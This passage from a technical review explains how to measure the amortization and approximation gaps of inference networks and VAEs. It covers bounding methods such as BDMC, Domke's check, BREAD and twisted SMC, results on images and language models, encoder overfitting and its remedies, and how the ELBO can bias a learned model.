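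In the example with two peaks, where the gap measured with the IWAE bound was zero, the symmetrized KL is 25 nats, because half of the simulated values of z come from the peak that the network missed and q gives them almost no probability. The check is more likely to miss a smaller peak. If the peak missed by the network held only 1% of the posterior for every x, there would be a 37% chance that none of 100 simulated pairs came from it.

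The symmetrized KL equals the inference gap plus the forward KL, so a low value means that both are low. A high value is harder to interpret, because it doesn't separate the approximation gap from the amortization gap and it includes errors that training with the ELBO does little to correct. For the correlated Gaussian posterior, a network that returns the best independent Gaussian has an inference gap of 0.51 nats but a symmetrized KL of 1.78. A network that returns the true standard deviations has the same symmetrized KL, though its inference gap is 0.76 nats larger. Domke regards such disagreements between the two measures as arguably a flaw of variational inference and not of the diagnostic.

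Some analysts improve a network's answer by drawing M values from it and keeping one at random, with probability proportional to its importance weight. The density of the kept value is intractable, so the check doesn't apply directly, but Domke derived a version that bounds the symmetrized KL from above. The first bracket becomes the logarithm of the average weight of the true z and M − 1 draws from q. The second uses the average weight of M draws from q, which gives the IWAE bound. For the doctor, using two draws instead of one lowers the upper bound on the symmetrized KL from 0.125 to 0.057 nats.

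### From simulated data to real data

BDMC and Domke's check both need an exact posterior sample, which isn't available for a real observation. In 2015, Grosse and colleagues knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds on real-world data. Lower bounds can still be computed, and subtracting the network's ELBO from a lower bound is unlikely to overstate the inference gap by much. The analyst can therefore show that a network is wrong by at least some amount, but can't use these bounds to show that it is nearly right.

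Observations that the model produces fairly often are an exception. The analyst can simulate pairs of z and x until x matches the real observation, and the z from that pair is an exact posterior sample. Matching a positive test at the clinic takes about 17 simulated patients on average. This kind of rejection sampling is impractical for a photograph because the model would almost never reproduce it pixel by pixel.

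Otherwise, the analyst has to assume that the network is about as accurate on real data as on simulated data. That assumption is weakest when the prior is very broad, as priors on noise levels and similar quantities often are, because simulated datasets may then look nothing like real ones. Domke narrowed the priors in a model of hospital death rates for this reason. Averaging over simulated data can also hide errors that occur in only a small share of cases. If the clinic's doctor is exactly right about every patient who tests negative, the average symmetrized KL over all patients is only 0.007 nats, even though it is 0.125 nats for those who test positive.

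Grosse and colleagues proposed a protocol in 2016 for making the simulated data more relevant, which they named BREAD (Bounding Divergences with Reverse Annealing):

1. Fit the model to the real dataset and note the estimated hyperparameters, such as the noise level.
2. Simulate new parameters and data with those hyperparameters.
3. Run a number of MCMC steps from the simulated values to get an approximate posterior sample, since the hyperparameters didn't come from the prior.
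4. Run AIS in both directions on the simulated data to bound the sampler's error.
5. Run forward AIS on the real and the simulated data, with chains of different lengths, and check that the lower bounds level off in a similar way.

In a test on a regression model, the upper bounds were indistinguishable whether step 3 used 10 MCMC steps or 10,000. In another test, on a real health dataset, the two curves in step 5 leveled off at about the same rate. But matching curves don't prove that the sampler does equally well on both datasets. Grosse and colleagues call the comparison heuristic and say they would prefer a stronger one. The protocol also exposed a bug in how the programming language WebPPL sampled from multivariate Gaussians, which they found after the supposed upper bound came out well below the lower bound.

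BREAD validates a sampler. With an inference network, there is the further difficulty that the simulated data used in the direct check may differ from the data the network was trained on. This doesn't arise when scientists train a network on a fixed simulator, because the check then measures its average error on the same kind of data. But a VAE's encoder is trained on real images, and images simulated from the decoder may differ from them, so the check could overstate the encoder's error on real images.

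### Two-sided bounds for a language model

The same methods work on text. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues measured how well networks can fill in a missing passage in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024). Their base model was TinyStories-33M, which is small and writes simple children's stories. The observation x was 10 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the latent variable z was the 15 tokens between a fixed opening phrase and x. The base model supplied the prior over z and the likelihood of x. To get an exact posterior sample, they had the model write all 25 tokens, treated the last 10 as the observation and kept the first 15 as the sample.

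They bounded log p(x) with sequential Monte Carlo, a relative of AIS that builds K passages one token at a time. After each token, it copies the promising passages and drops the others. A learned "twist" function estimates how promising an unfinished passage is, given the tokens that must follow. The product of the average weights at each step is an unbiased estimate of p(x), and its logarithm is a lower bound on log p(x). For the upper bound, one of the K passages is the exact sample, and the procedure always keeps at least one copy of it. Both bounds converge on log p(x) as K grows.

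Once they had a close estimate of log p(x), they could estimate the reverse and forward KL for any network that fills in passages. Their networks took the continuation as an input, so inference was amortized, and they averaged each KL over 2,000 continuations. The best network, trained on exact posterior samples, had a reverse KL of 13.3 nats and a forward KL of 4.9. A network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had a reverse KL of 19.4 and a forward KL of 14.1. An error in the estimate of log p(x) would raise one KL and lower the other by the same amount, so their sum doesn't depend on the estimate. This sum is the symmetrized KL from Domke's check, and it was 18.2 nats for the best network.

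A reverse KL of 13.3 nats is a large error for 15 tokens. On a geometric average, the best network gives the passages it generates about 580,000 times the probability that the true posterior gives them. Most of this error is presumably amortization gap, because a network that generates one token at a time can in principle represent almost any distribution over passages. Zhao and colleagues did not fit a separate network to each continuation, which would be needed to confirm this. In two other tasks, they trained each network for one fixed condition, such as writing a one-star review with the older model GPT-2 Medium. The best of those networks came within about 1 nat of the posterior in both directions of KL, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much error amortization adds.

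Rejection sampling gave exact samples for these fixed conditions, so the upper bounds didn't depend on simulated observations. The number of attempts needed rises quickly when the condition is rare. In a variant that required a classifier to give a story a more than 99% probability of being toxic, an exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

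## How large the gaps have been found to be

Cremer and colleagues first measured the amortization and approximation gaps in 2018. The two were about equal on the easiest images they tried, but on the hardest the amortization gap was two and a half times as large as the approximation gap. In newer work on small models, the amortization gap is also often the larger of the two. Nobody appears to have published both gaps for a large model.

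### Digits, clothing and photographs

Cremer and colleagues trained VAEs on three collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and color photographs (CIFAR-10). They turned every pixel of the digits and clothing black or white. For the photographs, they rounded each pixel's three color values to 0 or 1, because checking their estimates of log p(x) on the originals would have taken too long. They called the result 3-bit CIFAR. Each model had 50 latent variables. The encoder for digits and clothing had two hidden layers of 200 units, and the decoder mirrored it. For the photographs, they used convolutional networks.

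To find q*, they refitted q separately to each of 1,000 training images of digits, 1,000 of clothing and 100 photographs. They stopped each search after ten consecutive 100-step averages of the ELBO failed to beat the previous best. On simulated images, their BDMC bounds on log p(x) agreed to within 0.1 nats for digits and clothing and 1 nat for photographs.

For the clothing model with an independent-Gaussian encoder, the average estimate of log p(x) was −97.47. The ELBO was −100.53 with the best Gaussians and −104.75 with the encoder's, so the approximation gap was 3.06 nats and the amortization gap was 4.22 nats. The table gives the results for all six models. The models labeled "flexible" used a family that can represent correlations and multiple peaks.

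| Images | Variational family | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) | Inference gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Independent Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 | 2.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Independent Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 | 6.35 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Independent Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |
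| 3-bit CIFAR | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 | 43.72 |

With independent Gaussians, the amortization gap accounts for 48% of the inference gap on digits, 58% on clothing and 72% on photographs. For scale, if the true posterior were itself an independent Gaussian, an encoder could get every standard deviation right but every mean wrong by the same number of standard deviations. An inference gap of 2.77 nats would then mean that each of the 50 means was off by a third of a standard deviation, and a gap of 52.22 nats would mean that each was off by 1.4 standard deviations.

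On photographs, the flexible family removed most of the approximation gap, but the amortization gap was still 42 nats. On digits, the flexible family reduced neither gap. But each row describes a separately trained model, and a decoder trained with a simple family tends to learn posteriors that suit that family.

### A larger encoder

If the encoder is the main source of error, making it bigger should reduce the error. Cremer and colleagues retrained the digit and clothing models with 500 units per hidden layer instead of 200, giving the encoder about three times as many weights. With independent Gaussians, the amortization gap fell from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on clothing and from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on digits.

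The approximation gap on clothing rose from 3.06 to 3.65 nats at the same time, so the inference gap fell by only 0.54. The ELBO rose by 2.02 nats, of which 1.48 came from a higher log p(x), because training with a better encoder had produced a better model of the images. Using the rise in the ELBO to measure the improvement in inference would therefore give a figure almost four times too large.

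A worse model can have a smaller inference gap. The original models were trained with a warm-up phase, during which the entropy of q counted for less in the objective. Without warm-up, the inference gap on clothing images fell from 7.28 to 4.34 nats, but the estimated log p(x) also fell, by 5.1 nats.

### How far the figures could be off

These measurements could be wrong in two ways. An underestimate of log p(x) makes the approximation gap look smaller than it is, and an incomplete search for q* counts part of the amortization gap as approximation gap. Apart from sampling noise, any error in the reported amortization gaps would therefore make them too low, while the approximation gaps could be too low or too high.

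Neither error would change which gap is larger for photographs. Raising log p(x) by the full 1 nat of the BDMC check would increase the approximation gap from 14.75 to 15.75 nats, still far below the amortization gap of 37.47. A better search would widen the difference. For digits, the two gaps differ by 0.09 nats, too little to tell which is larger.

It is less clear how far the figures apply elsewhere, because they come from small models and simplified images. The averages for photographs are based on only 100 examples. All the images came from the training set, and encoders do worse on images they haven't seen.

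### Models with nearly exact answers

Neither of these errors is a concern in the drug model of Rohleff and Schropp. The data are ten blood concentrations from each of 12 patients who took a single dose of theophylline. Each patient has three latent parameters: how fast the body absorbs the drug, how fast it eliminates it, and the volume through which the drug spreads. With so few parameters, numerical integration gives log p(x) almost exactly, and a deterministic search finds the best Gaussian.

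Summed over all 12 patients, the approximation gap was 0.06 nats and the amortization gap was 3.16 nats, so the encoder accounted for 98% of the combined gap. These Gaussians could have correlated coordinates, which gives them an advantage over the ones in the image study.

Rohleff and Schropp then removed the encoder and fitted each patient's Gaussian directly, with the same number of gradient steps per round. The ELBO was still 2.49 nats below the best possible value. Without a network, this loss can only be optimization gap. The gradients are noisy and the step size is fixed, so the parameters keep moving around the optimum. Much of the encoder's 3.16-nat loss probably has the same cause, although the comparison isn't exact because noise affects shared weights differently from separate parameters. The encoder levelled off sooner, after about 70 rounds instead of 160. The encoder's errors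 also had little effect on the estimates for the patient population, whose log-likelihood was only 0.14 nats below the maximum.

A toy problem gives a cleaner example of an encoder that is too small. In *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,000 observations from a known model with two latent variables and trained an encoder with two hidden units. They then added a second network that adjusts the encoder's weights for each input, and the average ELBO rose from −7.83 to −6.36. The model and the variational family were unchanged, so the whole gain of 1.47 nats was a reduction in the amortization gap. A wide enough plain encoder could do about as well, but it needed 116 parameters, compared with 68 for the adjustable one.

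Their results on real images are harder to interpret. On MNIST, the ELBO on test images improved from −79.42 to −78.68, but they kept training the decoder alongside the new encoder, so some or all of the gain may have come from a better decoder. Pollastro and colleagues considered direct analysis of the posterior infeasible for images and reported only the ELBO and its KL term. Cremer and colleagues had estimated both gaps on two of the same three datasets, though with much simpler decoders.

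### How the gap shrinks as data accumulate

A larger encoder can't make up for information it doesn't receive, as Margossian and Blei showed for time series. Young calculated how much this harms performance in his curve-predicting network, which averages features of n measurement locations.

With a single feature, the correct posterior variance is 1/(1 + αv), where v is the average of the squared feature over the n measurements and α grows in proportion to n. The network sees only the average of the feature itself, which in this model is uncorrelated with v. The best it can do is to assume that v has its expected value, 1. The real v varies around 1 with a variance of 1/(2n). For small errors, the KL divergence is about a quarter of the squared relative error in the variance, so the average gap is approximately

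α² / (8n(1 + α)²),

which approaches 1/(8n) as n grows. For 100 measurements the formula gives 0.00121 nats, and simulations gave 0.00122.

Averaging the products of features, called second-order pooling, provides the missing information. Young compared the two methods with three features and between 10 and 500 measurements:

| Measurements | Gap with plain averages (nats) | Gap with second-order pooling (nats) |
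|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0389 | 0.0240 |
| 50 | 0.0082 | 0.0016 |
| 100 | 0.0052 | 0.00053 |
| 500 | 0.0014 | 0.000028 |

The fitted gap falls as n^−0.81 for plain averages and n^−1.75 for second-order pooling, where n is the number of measurements. Young's theory gives orders of 1/n and 1/n². Doubling n cuts the fitted gap by 43% with plain averages and by 70% with second-order pooling. A flexible enough network could in principle remove the gap that remains with second-order pooling, because in this model the averaged products determine the posterior variance exactly, and Young predicted the variance from them only by linear regression.

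The advantage of second-order pooling also depends on the number of features. With 50 measurements and eight features, both methods had a gap of about 0.0017 nats, although pooling the products of the features takes 36 numbers instead of eight. The gaps were similar because the later features hardly affect this smooth type of curve.

These rates hold for an idealized network with a linear decoder, perfectly chosen features and a known prior over curves. When Young trained an ordinary network, he found an error that more measurements didn't remove. In the exact solution, the variance of a prediction depends on where the measurements are and not on their values. He kept the locations fixed, redrew the values, and recorded how much the network's predicted variance changed, since any change was an error. The part of this error caused by measurement noise shrank as the number of measurements grew,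 but the part caused by the curve itself stayed about the same from 5 measurements to 1,000.

### Locating the fault

When a network first summarizes the data and then produces a posterior from the summary, either step can fail. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* offers a way to tell which one did. Suppose the second step were perfect, so that it returned the exact posterior given the summary s. The remaining error, averaged over datasets, would be

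E[ KL( p(θ|x) || p(θ|s) ) ] = I(θ; x) − I(θ; s),

where θ stands for the parameters and I for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The error is zero only if the summary retains everything the data reveal about the parameters.

Mutual information is hard to compute, so the proposed diagnostic uses correlations instead:

1. Run the summary network on many datasets, and get the posterior means for the same datasets from a reliable method such as MCMC.
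2. Find the combinations of summary values and of posterior means that correlate most strongly, then the next strongest, and so on (canonical correlation analysis).
3. Look at the weakest of these correlations, ρ_min.

A ρ_min near 1 means the summary preserves every direction in the posterior means. If the network's posterior is still poor, the second step is probably the cause. A low ρ_min means the summary loses at least one direction or preserves it only weakly.

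Using the true parameters of simulated datasets in place of the posterior means avoids the MCMC runs. But even a perfect summary then has a ρ_min below 1, because the data don't fully determine the parameters. The maximum is √(1 − v), where v is the share of the prior variance that remains, on average, in the least certain direction of the posterior. If v is 0.36, for example, ρ_min can't exceed 0.8.

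In one test, a network had to infer 17 parameters from simulated images of gravitational lensing, in which a massive object bends the light of a more distant source. With two different designs for the second step, ρ_min was 0.61 and 0.73, so the problem lay in the summaries. Adding a training objective that made the summary predict the posterior means raised ρ_min to at least 0.87 and improved the posteriors. The same objective brought no consistent improvement in a study of how mice share gut microbes, where ρ_min was already high for three of the four summary designs.

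The diagnostic gives a correlation, not nats, so its results can't be added to the gaps in the image study. It also checks only whether the summary preserves the posterior means. A summary that loses information about the posterior variance, as plain averages do in Young's model, could still score well.

### Larger models

The evidence for large models is indirect. Zhao and colleagues measured inference gaps on a language model that was tiny by current standards, and they didn't separate the amortization gap from the variational gap.

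Image compression comes closest to a practical test of the amortization gap. A learned codec is a type of VAE. The encoder turns a picture into latent values, which the codec rounds and stores, and the decoder reconstructs the picture from them. The training objective weighs file size against distortion and approximates the negative ELBO, so an amortization gap makes compression worse, as *Improving Inference for Neural Image Compression* (2020) points out. According to the review *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), optimizing the latent values separately for each picture can improve compression without changing the decoder, so encoders in practical codecs evidently still don't find the best values. But the improvement doesn't measure the amortization gap alone, because some of these methods also reduce the error from rounding.

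*Reducing The Amortization Gap of Entropy Bottleneck In End-to-End Image Compression* (2022) reports an "amortization gap" for several codecs, but it uses the term in a different sense, for the extra bits needed when every image shares one learned prior over latent values. Those extra bits would remain even with a perfect encoder.

Computation is one obstacle to measuring both gaps in a large model. The AIS settings in the 2018 study require about 10 million gradient evaluations through the decoder for a single image. Refitting q for a sample of inputs would take much less computation and would give a lower bound on the amortization gap, even in a model where AIS is impractical.

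## Inference networks on data they were not trained on

Cremer and colleagues' figures for the amortization gap came from images on which they had trained the encoder. People use amortized networks on new observations, where the network can do much worse. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, define the generalization gap of amortized inference as the average over new observations of

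KL(q||p) − KL(q*||p),

where q is the trained network's answer and q* is the best member of the variational family for that observation. This is the formula for the amortization gap, applied to new data. Zhang and colleagues treat the two gaps as different because they assume a network powerful enough to have no amortization gap on its training data. Real networks usually have some gap there too, and the encoder is overfitting if the gap is larger on new data.

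### Why a richer family may not help

Suppose z has a standard normal prior and x equals z plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The posterior is then a Gaussian with mean x/2 and variance 1/2. Now suppose a very flexible network has memorized its training data, so that it returns the exact posterior for each training value of x and, for any other x, the posterior of the nearest training value. Its amortization gap on the training data is zero. For a new x at a distance d from the nearest training value, its mean is off by d/2, which gives a gap of d²/4 nats. At d = 0.5 the gap is 0.06 nats, but across 50 independent copies of this problem, each with d = 0.5, the total is 3.1 nats.

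A richer variational family wouldn't reduce this gap, because the Gaussian family already includes every true posterior and the network outputs the wrong Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues make the same point more generally. The training objective depends only on the network's approximations for the training data. A richer family can improve those approximations, but nothing in the objective trains the network to produce good ones for other inputs.

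### Evidence that encoders overfit

Wu and colleagues found an early sign of the problem when they compared the encoder-based IWAE bound with AIS for VAEs trained on handwritten digits with continuous gray levels. The IWAE bound fell below the true log-likelihood by at least 33.2 nats on training images and 187.4 nats on test images, so the encoder's draws were much less useful for new images.

The decoder overfitted as well. In the VAE with 50 latent variables, the AIS estimate of log p(x) was 307 nats lower on test images than on training images. With 10 latent variables, the difference was 86 nats.

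Cremer and colleagues trained four VAEs on 50,000 images of clothing: a standard model, one with a more flexible variational family, one with a larger decoder and one with a larger encoder. During training, they tracked both gaps on small samples of training and held-out images. In all four models, the approximation gap was about the same on training and held-out images, which suggests that the true posteriors for the two sets were similar in shape. The encoder overfitted more than the decoder in every model.

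Their curves also show the limits of a larger encoder, which had reduced the amortization gap on training images. By the end of training, the models with the larger encoder and the flexible family had similar log p(x) on held-out images, but the ELBO was significantly lower with the larger encoder. A more flexible family can therefore generalize better than a larger encoder, although the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

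Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a VAE's overfitting comes from the encoder. They trained a VAE on black-and-white digits for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set), and its test ELBO got worse as training went on. They then froze the decoder at various stages and retrained the encoder on the test images. With the retrained encoder, the test ELBO declined only marginally from earlier to later decoders. The decoder had therefore barely deteriorated, and most of the apparent overfitting came from the encoder.

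The retrained encoder may not have found the best q for every test image, which would make the true generalization gap larger than the measured one. They checked that its ELBO was about equal to an IWAE bound with 10 draws, which suggests that little error remained, though this check can fail to detect that q misses part of the posterior. The encoder overfitted with 16, 64 and 128 latent variables.

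Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders*, suggest why encoders are more vulnerable than decoders. The encoder receives exactly the same images in every epoch, while the decoder receives a fresh random draw of z each time and so rarely gets the same input twice.

### Smoothing the encoder

*Amortized Inference Regularization* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) argues for restricting the encoder, even though it then fits the training data less well. A more powerful encoder is the natural response to an amortization gap, but it can do worse on test data. On digits, an encoder with two hidden layers of 300 units had a test inference gap of 8.54 nats. With three layers of 1,000 units, the gap was 11.32 nats, and log p(x) on test images was 0.5 nats lower.

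Their aim is an encoder that gives similar answers for similar inputs. One way to get this is to cap the size of the encoder's weights. Another is denoising, which adds random noise to the encoder's input during training but still scores its answer against the posterior for the clean image. Shu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited capacity and under simplifying assumptions, the best denoising encoder returns a weighted average of the training posteriors, with more weight on those whose images are closer to the input. (The average is over what statisticians call natural parameters. For Gaussians with equal variances, this amounts to averaging the means.)

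In the example above, suppose the training values are 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. For x = 0, the denoising encoder puts 88% of the weight on the correct posterior and 12% on the other, which creates a gap of about 0.004 nats where the memorizing network had none. For a new x of 0.5, the denoising encoder weights the two equally and gets exactly the right answer, while the memorizing network has a gap of 0.06 nats. With much more noise, the encoder would give nearly the same answer for every input and underfit.

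The table gives their test results for an encoder trained half on clean and half on noisy inputs. They chose the noise level using separate validation images.

| Images | Number of training images | Inference gap, ordinary encoder (nats) | Inference gap, denoising encoder (nats) | Gain in log p(x) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 50,000 | 8.54 | 6.34 | 0.47 |
| Characters from many alphabets (OMNIGLOT) | 23,000 | 12.03 | 12.56 | 1.01 |
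| Object outlines (Caltech 101 Silhouettes) | 4,100 | 28.90 | 23.40 | 0.50 |

Denoising reduced the inference gap on digits and outlines but not on the OMNIGLOT characters. The generative model improved on all three datasets, because the decoder trains alongside the encoder and a smoother encoder makes the decoder less likely to overfit the training set.

### Training on the model's own samples

Zhang and colleagues object that a restricted encoder still learns only from a finite training set. Assuming that the variational family contains the true posterior, they propose a consistency requirement: if the generative model exactly matches the source of the data, the encoder should converge to the true posterior for every observation from that source. Ordinary VAE training doesn't meet this requirement, because the encoder can memorize the training images even with a perfect decoder. Smoothing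 doesn't meet it either. In the example, the denoising encoder's output for x = 0 is slightly wrong, and a better model wouldn't correct it.

A perfect model can, however, generate as many new observations as the encoder needs. Zhang and colleagues use this in a method they call reverse sleep:

1. Draw z from the prior and generate an image x from the decoder.
2. Run the encoder on x and compute the ELBO.
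3. Adjust the encoder's weights to raise the ELBO, leaving the decoder unchanged.
4. Repeat with a new image.

Reverse sleep is named after the wake-sleep algorithm, which also trains its inference network on generated data but minimizes the forward KL. To test the method with a perfect model, Zhang and colleagues treated a trained decoder as the true source of the data. They generated 10,000 training images and 1,000 test images from it, then trained new encoders from scratch. Reverse sleep gave the best test ELBO, followed by the sleep phase of wake-sleep and then ordinary training.

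Real decoders are imperfect, so an encoder trained only on their output may do badly on real images. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the encoder on half real images from the training set and half images generated by the model, a method they call reverse half-asleep training. On black-and-white digits, it beat both ordinary training and pure reverse sleep, which uses only generated images.

For color photographs (CIFAR-10), decoding draws from the prior often produced blurry or invalid images. The workaround was to encode a training photograph, draw z from the distribution the encoder outputs, and decode that z. Images made this way probably stay closer to the training set, which weakens the argument that the encoder has an unlimited supply of new data.

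To compare their method with denoising, they held the decoder fixed and retrained only the encoder. Half-asleep training raised the test ELBO by about 7 nats per image on black-and-white digits, 16 on gray digits and 43 on photographs. Denoising, at the best of the noise levels they tried, raised it by about 5, 15 and 2 nats. These figures are converted from bits per pixel value. The two methods are close on digits, but half-asleep training is clearly better on photographs. Because the decoder was fixed, the comparison leaves out one of the benefits that Shu and colleagues claim for denoising, an improved decoder.

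Half-asleep training takes extra computation to generate the images, but adds none to each query. On black-and-white digits, it compressed images as well as seven steps of per-image refitting, which would have more than doubled the compression time. The best time to start it depends on the data. On black-and-white digits, Zhang and colleagues got a better test ELBO by using it from the start than by waiting until the decoder had finished training. On gray digits, waiting worked best, and using it from the start gave worse results than ordinary training, perhaps because the decoder couldn't yet produce valid images early in training.

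### Samples from a better model

The quality of the VAE's own images limits half-asleep training. Xiao and colleagues instead used a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps and models the data more accurately than a VAE. They trained one on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, then trained a VAE entirely on its output. On test photographs, this VAE's amortization gap was 289 nats, compared with 836 for a VAE trained on the original photographs. The same method reduced the gap from 1,136 to 593 nats on images of clothing and from 20 to 7 on images of digits. Each VAE learned its own decoder, so some of the reduction may come from posteriors that are easier to approximate.

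The diffusion model can't add information about photographs beyond what its training set and design contain. It helps by generating plausible images that lie between the training images. Flipping, rotating and rescaling the training photographs gave most of the same benefit, with a gap of 328 nats. Xiao and colleagues also found little improvement from using more than about ten times as many synthetic photographs as real ones. In their tests on photographs, training on synthetic images beat half-asleep training, and combining the two didn't help further.

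Their results show that a VAE can have similar ELBOs on training and test data and still have a poor encoder. Training on synthetic data reduced the difference between the two ELBOs from 842 to 5 nats, but the amortization gap was still 289 nats. This VAE was not trained on the original training photographs, so its encoder did about equally badly on them and on the test photographs.

Xiao and colleagues also found that the effect of enlarging a VAE depends on where the weights are added. With few latent variables, widening the internal layers of the encoder and decoder eventually lowered the test ELBO, much as Shu and colleagues found with a larger encoder. Adding latent variables, which also enlarges the layers next to them, reduced the amortization gap. With enough latent variables, widening the internal layers improved the test ELBO.

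### Inputs from a different source

In these experiments, the test images came from the same source as the training images. Inputs from elsewhere may be much further from anything in the training set. The memorizing network's gap grows with the square of the distance, so it is 6.25 nats for an x 5 units from the nearest training value. Training on samples from the model helps little, because the model rarely generates such values. A scientist with a simulator can always avoid memorization by generating more training data, but the real data may not resemble the simulations.

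Shreshtth and colleagues write that the errors of amortized methods under different kinds of deployment shift remain "largely uncharacterized". They tested a Deep Sets network and a Transformer on linear regression. Each simulated dataset had 20 unknown coefficients, drawn from a normal prior with a standard deviation of 9, which the networks estimated from pairs of inputs and noisy outputs. The 5,400 training datasets had Gaussian noise of variance 1, while the test datasets had Gaussian, skewed or multi-peaked noise.

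The table shows the squared error after 500 epochs, summed over the 20 coefficients and averaged over datasets.

| Noise in the test data | Deep Sets | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, as in training | 3.65 | 0.81 |
| Skewed | 3.62 | 0.80 |
| Several peaks | 4.35 | 0.96 |

Noise with several peaks raised the error by 19% for Deep Sets and 18% for the Transformer, while skewed noise made almost no difference. The choice of network and the length of training both mattered far more than the type of noise. The error of Deep Sets was over four times that of the Transformer, but after 50 epochs, the Transformer's error on Gaussian noise was still 14.5, about twice that of Deep Sets.

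This was a mild test because the skewed noise had the same mean and variance as the Gaussian noise, and the prior on the coefficients and the distribution of the inputs stayed the same. The expected squared error of a linear method such as least squares depends on the noise only through its mean and variance, so a network that had learned something close to least squares would show no change in that error.

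The test measured the error of a single best guess, so it doesn't show whether a network's posterior would be too narrow or too wide. It also doesn't isolate the amortization gap. The training model assumes Gaussian noise, so when the noise isn't Gaussian, even the exact posterior under that model is wrong.

In another experiment, Shreshtth and colleagues trained a Transformer on datasets of 400 to 500 observations and tested it on datasets of 50 to 1,000. They also varied the share of coefficients equal to zero. For each size, they measured how much the Transformer's estimates varied between datasets generated from the same coefficients. When 20% of the coefficients were zero, the standard deviation was 0.53 with 50 observations, 0.14 with 500 and 0.06 with 1,000. When 95% were zero, it was 0.41, 0.085 and 0.04.

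Least squares would have a standard deviation of less than 0.2 with 50 observations, about 0.045 with 500 and about 0.03 with 1,000. In the 20% case, the Transformer was roughly three times as variable as least squares with 50 or 500 observations, and twice as variable with 1,000. By this measure, it did no worse relative to least squares outside the range of dataset sizes it had trained on. But the standard deviation doesn't include systematic error, so it would be zero even for a network that returned the same estimate for every dataset.

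## How a learned model adapts to a weak inference network

The ELBO is the log-likelihood minus the reverse KL, so a VAE's decoder can raise it by moving the model's posterior towards a distribution the encoder can produce. If this reduces the KL by more than it lowers the log-likelihood, training makes the model fit the data worse.

### A worse model with a higher ELBO

Suppose diseases A and B each affect 10% of a clinic's patients, independently of each other, and everyone with at least one of them gets a rash, so 19% of patients have a rash. The clinic is choosing between two models, both of which fix the prevalence of each disease at 10%. In the first, which is correct, either disease causes the rash. In the second, only A does, so 10% of patients should have one.

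The variational family gives A and B separate, independent probabilities. Under the correct model, a patient with a rash has only A with probability 47%, only B with probability 47%, and both with probability 5%. Having neither is impossible, and an independent distribution can rule that out only by making one disease certain. The best it can do is to make A certain and give B a 10% chance, or the reverse, which leaves a gap of 0.64 nats. Under the second model, a rash proves A and reveals nothing about B, so the gap is zero. Patients without a rash have no gap under either model. The averages per patient are:

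| Model | Log-likelihood (nats) | Approximation gap (nats) | ELBO (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either disease causes the rash (correct) | −0.486 | 0.122 | −0.608 |
| Only A causes the rash | −0.523 | 0 | −0.523 |

The wrong model has the higher ELBO. Its posterior gives a patient with a rash a 10% chance of having B, when the real chance is 53%. A larger inference network wouldn't help, because this calculation already assumes the best distributions in the family. An amortization gap can have the same effect, because training can also raise the ELBO by moving the model away from posteriors that the network approximates badly.

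The same reversal happens with real data. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2019), in *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference*, trained one VAE on OMNIGLOT characters in the usual way and another with a method that refines the encoder's output for each image before updating the decoder. On test images, the second model had the higher estimated log-likelihood (−88.80 nats against −89.83). But when they fitted a Gaussian approximate posterior for each image separately, the second model had the lower ELBO (−90.24 against −89.88), so choosing between the two by ELBO would have selected the model that fits the data worse.

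### Bias in time-series models

Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, analyzed this bias before VAEs existed. They studied simple models with a hidden state that changes over time, alternating between fitting an approximate posterior and updating the model's parameters, and analytically derived systematic errors in the parameters. They also found that the approximation fails to carry uncertainty from one time step to the next, and that it can show the least uncertainty where it is least accurate.

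A two-day example shows how such an error arises. A quantity has a standard normal distribution on each day, with a correlation of λ between the days, and each day's measurement adds noise of variance 1. The analyst has a very large number of such pairs and wants to estimate λ, whose true value is 0.9. Maximum likelihood gives 0.9. With independent Gaussians as the variational family, the gap is

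−½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ = λ / (2 − λ²)

is the correlation in the posterior. This gap is 0.42 nats at λ = 0.9 and shrinks to zero as λ does. Maximizing the ELBO gives λ = 0.39, which costs 0.04 nats of log-likelihood and saves 0.40 nats of gap. The estimated model has far too little memory from one day to the next, and more data wouldn't correct it.

One might expect a richer variational family to reduce the bias. Turner and Sahani found, to their surprise, that simpler approximations, such as independent ones, can produce less bias than more structured ones. Rohleff and Schropp give an equation that helps explain this. At an optimum of the ELBO, with the best q for every observation,

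gradient of log-likelihood = gradient of approximation gap,

where both gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, θ. The parameters therefore depend on how steeply the gap changes with θ, not on how large it is. A gap that is large but constant causes no bias at all, while a smaller gap can cause a lot if it changes quickly.

In Rohleff and Schropp's theophylline model, this pull is tiny: the parameters that maximize the ELBO agree with the maximum-likelihood ones to three digits.

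A persistent amortization gap adds a separate error in the parameters. Rohleff and Schropp show that this error is at most on the order of the square root of the gap. They measure it from the ELBO's optimum, so their bound doesn't include the shift of that optimum away from the maximum likelihood estimate.

To address both errors, they update the model using K importance-weighted draws from a somewhat wider distribution around the encoder's output, rather than treating that output as the posterior. The remaining gradient of the log-likelihood is then at most a constant divided by K. This bound holds however badly the encoder is trained, although a worse encoder makes the constant larger. With 10 draws per patient, the amortization gap was still 2.05 nats, but the gradient of the log-likelihood fell from 3.5 to 0.25.

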